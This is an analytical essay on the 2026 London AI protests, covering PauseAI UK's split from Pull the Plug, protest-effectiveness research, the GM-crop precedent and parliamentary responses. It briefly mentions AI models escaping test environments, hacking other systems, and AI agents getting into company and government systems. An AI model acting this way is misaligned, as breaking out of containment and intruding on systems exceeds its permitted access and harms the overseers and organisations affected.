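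The tests also measure how people respond on average, while a small protest depends on unusual people. London has about nine million residents, so a crowd of 300 is equivalent to one in 30,000, and a sample of 3,467 would probably include no one that keen. The topic of extinction could fail to move nearly everyone and still be the best one for recruiting the few who will give up their Saturdays, or their jobs, as one PauseAI volunteer did.

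The founder who summarised the trial sees the same pattern outside the trial. Around 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, while a petition against one proposed data centre in small-town Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is much easier than marching. The comparison also depends on counting the London march as a protest about extinction, though many of the 300 came about other issues, including data centres.

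Some campaigners try to combine several concerns in a single message. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's work for the American debate, sets out a message that begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moves to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, then to possible catastrophes, and ends with what the government should do. This sequence is close to Miller's spectrum of risks. In London each subject had its own speaker, often outside a different office, so the marchers had to make the connections themselves.

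### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The ethics camp's main objection to a joint march is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether people's attention shifts this way. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

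Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that participants were more concerned about immediate risks, such as job losses and bias, than about hypothetical threats to humanity. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

This supports what Lurken told Transformer, that people can discuss both kinds of harm without setting one against the other. Hearing Fournes outside Google DeepMind probably did not make passers-by less likely to sympathise with the picture-book makers behind him. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large distraction effect, but they are less informative about a small one that builds up over years of headlines.

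The experiments also can't show what happens in institutions. Members of the public can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a minister can hold only so many meetings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, treats the result as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Much of the ethics camp's anger has been about institutions, so the experiments were unlikely to appease it.

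Philh had the opposite worry, that the other subjects had crowded out extinction. The finding about catastrophic headlines doesn't settle that either, because even if listeners can care about all these subjects at once, a march has time for a limited number of speeches. One of the speeches at this march was mostly about corporate power.

### Mixed people and mixed demands

Da Rui and Fournes borrowed Tilly's idea that movements impress leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Political scientists have since tested the idea, and some have added diversity to the list. A coalition march should do well on diversity and numbers, but is most likely to struggle with unity.

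For *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), Wouters showed people television news reports of a demonstration, altered so that the crowd appeared more or less diverse, well behaved, united, numerous and committed. Belgians watched a protest by asylum seekers, and Americans watched a Black Lives Matter protest against police brutality. Viewers' existing opinions strongly affected their reactions, but in both countries they were more supportive when the participants were diverse, behaved well and acted in unison. In the American experiment, this was partly because viewers identified more with the demonstrators.

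The crowds in these experiments could be both diverse and united because diversity referred to who was in the crowd, and all the demonstrators in a video were protesting about the same thing. An illustrator, a philosophy professor and a computing graduate walking side by side in King's Cross had the kind of diversity that seems to help. But they would have looked less united to anyone reading the placards, because some marchers were asking for a pause while others carried pictures of a sad-looking electrical socket.

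Politicians react somewhat differently. In an earlier experiment, published in 2017, Wouters and Walgrave showed similar news reports of an asylum protest to elected politicians in Belgium. The politicians' existing views again had strong effects, but the crowd's size and unity were especially persuasive. Unity is therefore the one quality that helped with both audiences. A coalition that doubles the turnout but confuses the message gains some influence with politicians because of its size, but loses some with both audiences because it seems less united. Neither experiment shows how many extra marchers would make up for the confusion, and neither concerned technology.

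Bystanders who might join a movement seem to like a similar combination. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* describes three online experiments in which people were most willing to take part when a movement focused on a single issue and had demographically mixed members. The London march could be seen as having one issue or several. A diner watching from the burger restaurant might have seen a protest about AI, while Philh counted a great many issues and wanted only one of them. The experiments don't show which way of counting matters, and people who say in an online survey that they would join a movement may never do so.

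The research most directly relevant to London is Mueller (2022), *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes*, which used software to compare the reasons that participants in 97 European and Latin American protests gave for attending. Such a measure would have rated the crowd outside OpenAI as highly cohesive if everyone had said "I don't want AI to kill us". Answers about copyright, water and loneliness would have lowered the rating. After allowing for other differences between the protests, Mueller found that more cohesive crowds were more likely to win concessions within three years. Mueller argues that decision-makers find a consistent message easier to understand and therefore more persuasive.

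Mueller also ran an experiment in South Africa. Respondents saw pictures of an imaginary protest in which the signs carried either similar or varied messages. The more cohesive the signs, the more likely people were to say they would vote for a tax increase to meet the protesters' demands, such as access to education. Random assignment rules out a possibility the first analysis left open, that cohesive protests succeed only because their organisers are more skilful or ask for easier things. However, the experiment tested members of the public answering a hypothetical question, so it doesn't rule out that explanation for how governments respond.

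Mueller illustrates the argument with two British protests. Take Back Parliament demanded proportional representation, and a referendum on the voting system followed. Occupy London demanded redistribution, clean energy, better health services and much else, and got no major response. Some MPs said they couldn't understand what the occupiers wanted. But besides a clear message, Take Back Parliament had an ally with seats to bargain with. The Liberal Democrats secured the referendum in 2010 as part of the deal that took them into government. PauseAI had signatures from MPs and peers, but no party in government wanted a pause.

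If Mueller is right, the London march would have done better to make one demand, and "slow down" was too vague to be that demand. The pause in principle was specific enough, but Pull the Plug's supporters hadn't agreed to it. As a compromise, Mueller suggests that movements with several causes give each protest its own theme, so that every issue gets a turn. The groups did something like this when they held separate marches later in the year, whether or not they had the research in mind.

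Another option is to discuss the differences until a common demand emerges. Levine argues in *The value of diversity and discussion within social movements* that a movement needs both varied views and shared objectives, and that its members can combine the two only by talking to each other. That is a good reason to hold the people's assembly, other than advising the government. But nobody in Queen Square seems to have asked participants to choose a demand that everyone could support.

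### The precedent of genetically modified crops

People who study AI protests often look to the campaign against genetically modified crops in Europe, because a mixed coalition took on wealthy companies and largely won. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had hardly heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Iceland, the British supermarket chain, abandoned modified ingredients in 1998, and the other large supermarkets had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five governments announced they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no new modified crops for several years.

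The campaigners against modified crops had quite different motives. Environmentalists feared for wildlife, consumer groups worried about food safety, some religious groups disliked meddling with nature, and farmers had their own reasons, which were not only financial. Yet nearly all of them could agree, without sharing a philosophy, on keeping the crops out of fields and shops.

The London groups had no such remedy, because any policy that marchers might have meant by "slow down" would have left some of their concerns unaddressed. Like the experiments, the history of modified crops therefore supports uniting people with many motives behind one demand. It offers less support for a coalition that also has several demands.

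It also raises a doubt about Transformer's view that only a mass movement can influence AI. The campaign against genetically modified crops doesn't seem to have needed marches of tens of thousands. Small groups won a lot of publicity with stunts, such as dressing as superheroes to occupy the offices of the seed company Monsanto, and sympathetic parties in several governments did much of the remaining work. Three hundred people might be enough to influence AI if they had similar allies.

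But this is a single case, and people study it because the campaigners won. They were also lucky. In 1996 the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and in 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved modified crops, but together they made the public much less willing to trust reassurances about food and biology. It is hard to know how far the campaign would have got without these events.

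The products also differ. Shoppers would miss little by giving up modified crops, and anyone could avoid them by switching brands. Many people enjoy using AI, and it is built into so many services that they would struggle to boycott it. Frontier developers have been willing to lose a great deal of money for years, so a fall in sales might worry them less than it worried supermarkets. A European government could ban a crop within its borders, but a British ban on frontier training would leave OpenAI free to continue in California.

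The precedent is more useful as a guide to choosing partners. Farmers and environmentalists could work together because a single rule would satisfy both. Giving artists the right to refuse permission might similarly satisfy both PauseAI and the picture-book makers, since developers would have to remove the artists' work and might then find large models harder to train. PauseAI would have more difficulty finding a shared rule with Kent, whose audits of social media algorithms could go ahead in full without limiting what OpenAI builds.

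## What the groups did after February

By the end of 2026 PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug were marching separately, although PauseAI UK had been pleased with the joint march. In the spring Miller reviewed the branch's first year for possible donors and called the march "a great success of coalition building". In the following months he wanted to hold an ambitious conference in London and, around the same time, a protest at least twice as big as the one in King's Cross. People who signed up for the conference would be easy to invite to the protest. His plans did not include another march with Pull the Plug.

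Miller still wanted PauseAI UK to focus its message on future AI, partly because he expected this to help the group grow faster than movements concerned with existing harms. He also wanted the group to stay non-partisan by sticking to one issue and using politically neutral language, which is hard to guarantee at a march where other groups also speak.

Money may have been another reason. PauseAI Global was going to stop funding the branch at the end of June, and the branch would then have to raise about £100,000 a year itself. Soon after the review came out, the branch had raised about £5,000. Many of the most likely donors worried mainly about extinction, and some of them would have shared philh's opinion of the speeches.

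### The September surge

In one future Miller imagined, PauseAI UK has 10,000 dedicated volunteers. After an AI "warning shot", an alarming incident that falls short of a catastrophe, they protest outside Downing Street every day until the government opens negotiations for a pause.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, which looks for flaws in the company's own safety methods, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Two days later Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down". An American campaign collected these statements in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

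Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days, after these warnings and a run of stories about AI agents hacking companies. Miller said growth had been fairly steady for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

Hubinger's warning became more frightening in Foot's account. Hubinger had been talking about the next ten years, the period given in IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), but Foot described a 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", only about four years away. Miller told Foot that without a pause in AI development, 10 per cent was "somewhat optimistic".

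PauseAI took the warning to Downing Street the following week. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September and IBTimes UK to the Wednesday, so one may be wrong, or there may have been two protests. A volunteer, Laiba Rehman, helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, Rehman has put her astrophysics studies at Leicester on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, and she cries about it a few times a week.

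Miller told Foot that PauseAI was asking for something easier than climate campaigners were, because "we are not asking people to stop using energy". This was a sensible way to reassure a newspaper's readers, but it would have been strange to say in February, when Extinction Rebellion's volunteers were in the crowd and a professor complained about the electricity that data centres use.

The surge fits Miller's expectation that frightened people would look for a group that was clearly about what had frightened them. PauseAI didn't need Pull the Plug to reach someone who had just read about Hubinger's 10 per cent. But signing up may only mean leaving an email address. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the roughly 1,000 people who reportedly marched with PauseAI in November equalled at most 5 per cent of the new supporters, and some of the marchers had been supporters for years.

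Journalists went on combining the concerns that Miller was keeping apart. One Huck feature included Rehman alongside artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. It then used the words "Forget killer robots" to move from her fear of extinction to job cuts at Barclays and to artists whose work AI companies had taken without permission.

### Two marches in two weeks

| | PauseAI UK | Pull the Plug |
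|---|---|---|
| Title | March Against AI Extinction | March Against The Machines |
| Date | 21 November | 5 December |
| Main concern | Extinction | Harms that AI is already causing, and who controls it |
| Main demand | A moratorium on advanced AI | Regulation and binding citizens' assemblies |
| Reported turnout | Around 1,000 | Hundreds |

PauseAI had settled on the mild title "AI Safety March" for the February protest, but it put extinction in the title of the November protest. Miller promised that the November protest would be the world's largest AI safety demonstration "by a substantial margin" and said he hoped almost everyone in London's AI safety community would come. He was appealing to people like philh, who had been willing to consider another PauseAI protest but probably not a joint one.

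Mills, writing for a trade news site, put the turnout at around 1,000 and reported that PauseAI described the event as its largest rally to date. Mills doesn't mention an independent count or name any partner. In Mills's summary, the marchers wanted the moratorium to last until there were "verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls". If that is close to PauseAI's own wording, the group had kept the February coalition's interest in democratic control while marching without its partner.

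If the figure is right, the November protest was more than three times the size of the February one and easily met Miller's target. Growing from 300 people to 1,000 in just under nine months means doubling about every five months, while Miller had estimated seven. PauseAI itself may have grown faster, because Miller said half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug. Growing from 150 people to 1,000 would mean doubling in a little over three months. But most of this growth may have happened in one week in September, so it would be unwise to expect that rate to continue.

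Pull the Plug marched from the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place to Downing Street behind giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The campaign wants ministers to act, so this route suited it better than a tour of company offices. Socialist Worker, the newspaper of a small far-left party, reported on the march the same day in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026). The article quotes Tom, from Pull the Plug, calling AI "extractive capitalism at its worst". Using that phrase from a PauseAI platform would have broken Miller's rule about neutral language.

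A group of 35 people had come by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks wants to build a data centre and a battery storage site near Great Torrington. If the crowd was no bigger than February's, they made up more than a tenth of it. Paul, one of the campaigners, told Socialist Worker that the whole town was against the plan. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about drought. XLinks says its cooling system would reuse water rather than drain the local supply, but she said it would still need billions of litres in an extremely dry year.

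Another speaker, Hajera, came from Nijjor Manush, which opposes a data centre on the site of the old Truman Brewery in Brick Lane, east London. She complained that the housing minister, Angela Rayner, had disregarded the objections of residents and the local council. The development also includes luxury homes and offices. Hajera's main fear was gentrification, so her neighbours would have much the same grievance if the developer replaced the data centre with more flats.

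In February, data centres had come up mainly as a national problem, with figures in gigawatts. In December some of the marchers were trying to stop a particular data centre, which gave them a clear aim and a local authority to lobby. Opposing a project in Devon also gave them less reason to care what OpenAI trains in California.

Pull the Plug had invited people to march in blocs, and its sign-up form offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, as well as "other". It had no bloc for people worried about extinction, so PauseAI's supporters would have had to march under "other". The invitation above the form covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright and discrimination, but didn't mention extinction.

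The form shows whom Pull the Plug hoped to attract, but not who came. A trade union bloc would have been a change from February, when no union seems to have taken part as an organisation. Socialist Worker wrote in the caption to its picture of the march that unions, artists, anti-racists and health campaigners "have an interest in opposing AI", which is a reason for them to come but not evidence that they did. There is better evidence for the student and climate blocs. A student called Thea spoke about graduating into a stagnant economy, and Extinction Rebellion took part.

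Extinction Rebellion was probably a prominent partner in the march but not an equal of Pull the Plug, though its exact role is uncertain. Mills calls it a joint organiser but credits it alone in the headline. Kumar's article for a Telugu-language Indian news site, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (2026), lists it with Pull the Plug among the groups that took part. Socialist Worker names only Pull the Plug as the organiser, and Pull the Plug said in its publicity that it would lead the march.

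Duncan McCann, who runs technology work at the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings court cases, also joined the march, according to Mills. Green Christian, an environmental group, told its supporters about the march in a notice that borrowed much of its wording from Pull the Plug. The group added "psycho-spiritual" harms to the campaign's list and recommended Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Pull the Plug's coalition was still growing more varied, but it was drawing on people who object to what AI companies are doing now.

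Turnout at both marches offers some support for Miller's prediction that a group focused on future AI would grow faster. PauseAI's crowd more than tripled, while Pull the Plug's stayed in the hundreds, which could mean anything from 250 to 900 people. But the comparison overstates PauseAI's advantage, because researchers at the leading companies had just spent a week telling the public that PauseAI's main fear was reasonable, and Pull the Plug had no similar help.

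### Whether they had fallen out

No report of either march describes a quarrel between the groups, and separate marches are weak evidence of one. The groups already had separate demands and sign-up pages in February, when they shared little more than a route and a stage. By November PauseAI could expect a record crowd on its own, so it had less to gain from a joint march.

There is also no sign that either group promoted or officially joined the other's march. Miller's appeal for the November march mentioned only PauseAI UK. Three days before its own march, Pull the Plug was advertising a placard-making session, the march and a discussion afterwards, but PauseAI's march had already happened, so there was no reason to advertise it. Pull the Plug had invited "any and all organisations and individuals concerned about the impacts of AI", which includes PauseAI, and individual supporters may well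 have gone to both marches. According to Mills, one placard at the December march read "Stop AI before it stops us", a message that would also have suited PauseAI's march.

The alliance doesn't seem to have ended in anger, and it may not have ended at all if the groups still talk and would march together again for the right occasion. But neither group's public activities that autumn included the kind of regular joint work Rogers had suggested.

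### A citizens' assembly without the government

Pull the Plug ended its December march with a people's assembly, as the coalition had done in February. This time, it invited participants to respond to the results of "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI", which it said had produced a democratic mandate. Its website still called on the government to fund such an assembly.

The assembly was probably a sitting of Assemble's House of the People. The House first sat in July 2025 and has since added an "AI Sitting" to its website, which is identified in its web address as a UK citizens' assembly on AI. If this was the assembly, Pull the Plug's partnership with Assemble had outlasted its partnership with PauseAI.

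Pull the Plug's invitation doesn't include the members' recommendations, but the first sitting gives some idea of how such a body works. According to House of the People's *The People's Charter*, 85 members were chosen by lottery from more than 1,000 applicants to reflect the population. They heard from delegates of local assemblies on the first day and from experts on the second, then debated and voted on the third. More than 85% agreed on top priorities that included taxing wealth, cutting ties with Israel and giving more power to citizens' assemblies.

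Members chosen by lot may have reached these conclusions freely, but a sceptical minister could point out that, by the organisers' account, a grassroots movement set the event's programme and its purpose was to demand change in the face of "wealth inequality, genocide and climate breakdown". An assembly with that purpose has settled some of its questions before anyone votes. The lottery would also have drawn from people who mostly agreed with each other if the 1,000 applicants had heard about it from campaigners, rather than from letters posted to random addresses, as is normal practice.

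Whoever convened the AI assembly, it was not the government, and ministers had made no promise to carry out its decisions. Pull the Plug had therefore got a citizens' assembly to talk about but not the binding one it had asked for in February.

### One slogan in America

Irreplaceable, a new American campaign group, called a national walkout for 20 October, a month before PauseAI's November march. The group used the slogan "Freeze AI Now" and listed 18 partners, including the trade union National Nurses United, the environmental groups Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, the AI safety group Stop the AI Race, and Schools Drop ICE.

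The partners all supported one demand, and the case for it combined the two camps' arguments. Irreplaceable told readers that the people building AI say it could kill everyone and are already "stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate". It compared the walkout to the 1982 march in New York, where about a million people called for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

The list shows that a nurses' union and an AI safety group put their names to the same sentence, but not that anyone walked out or that the partners agreed on what a freeze would stop. To Food & Water Watch, a freeze might mean stopping the construction of data centres, and to Stop the AI Race, stopping the training of more powerful models. The nuclear freeze was more precise, because its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons.

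American unions had already shown interest in this sort of alliance in March, when the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the country's main union federation, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside PauseAI. British unions had an opportunity to join one the day Foot met Miller outside Downing Street, because the Trades Union Congress was meeting in Brighton. Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told delegates there that the government had to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI.

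### The February demands in December

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could have met PauseAI's main February demand with one sentence each. Amodei wrote in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable. Two days later, Altman wrote that people could "lose control of the future to AI", and called this an outcome to avoid. Irreplaceable quoted both to show that the people in charge were worried.

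Neither man said in these remarks that he supported a pause in principle, meaning that he would stop if every other developer did, under independent checks. Slowing down is different from halting, and Altman described a danger without offering to act on it. Judging by these statements, Hassabis was still the only one of the three whom PauseAI could count as a supporter.

By this time PauseAI was putting more pressure on the government than on chief executives. Haigh had told the unions that ministers were ready to work with international partners and that there were "clearly huge risks" without proper guardrails, but she had not promised a pause or a law.

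Parliament went into more detail. On 18 November, three days before PauseAI's march, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI. One heading is "Power to stop", and others cover controls on training, mandatory incident reporting, and liability, the subject of the bill Miller has been promoting. A committee of MPs from three parties had taken up several of PauseAI UK's concerns, though there is no evidence that the marches influenced it.

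The committee's own aim is for AI to spread throughout the British economy, and it argues that this won't happen if people don't trust the technology. It believes recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. Many of the people who marched, in February or later, would see the spread of AI as the problem. The government also doesn't have to accept the committee's recommendations.

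There is no sign that the government has acted on citizens' assemblies. After a day-long discussion in the spring, the University of Edinburgh addressed its proposal for a permanent assembly on AI to the UK and Scottish governments. Neither appears to have adopted it. None of the ten gaps the MPs identified concerns giving the public a say.

Campaigners on present harms were having trouble getting any answer from the government. Parliament's human rights committee had warned in an autumn report that AI systems "further entrench and compound discrimination", and the government was due to respond by 14 November. On 1 December, a group of organisations and experts complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that no response had arrived.
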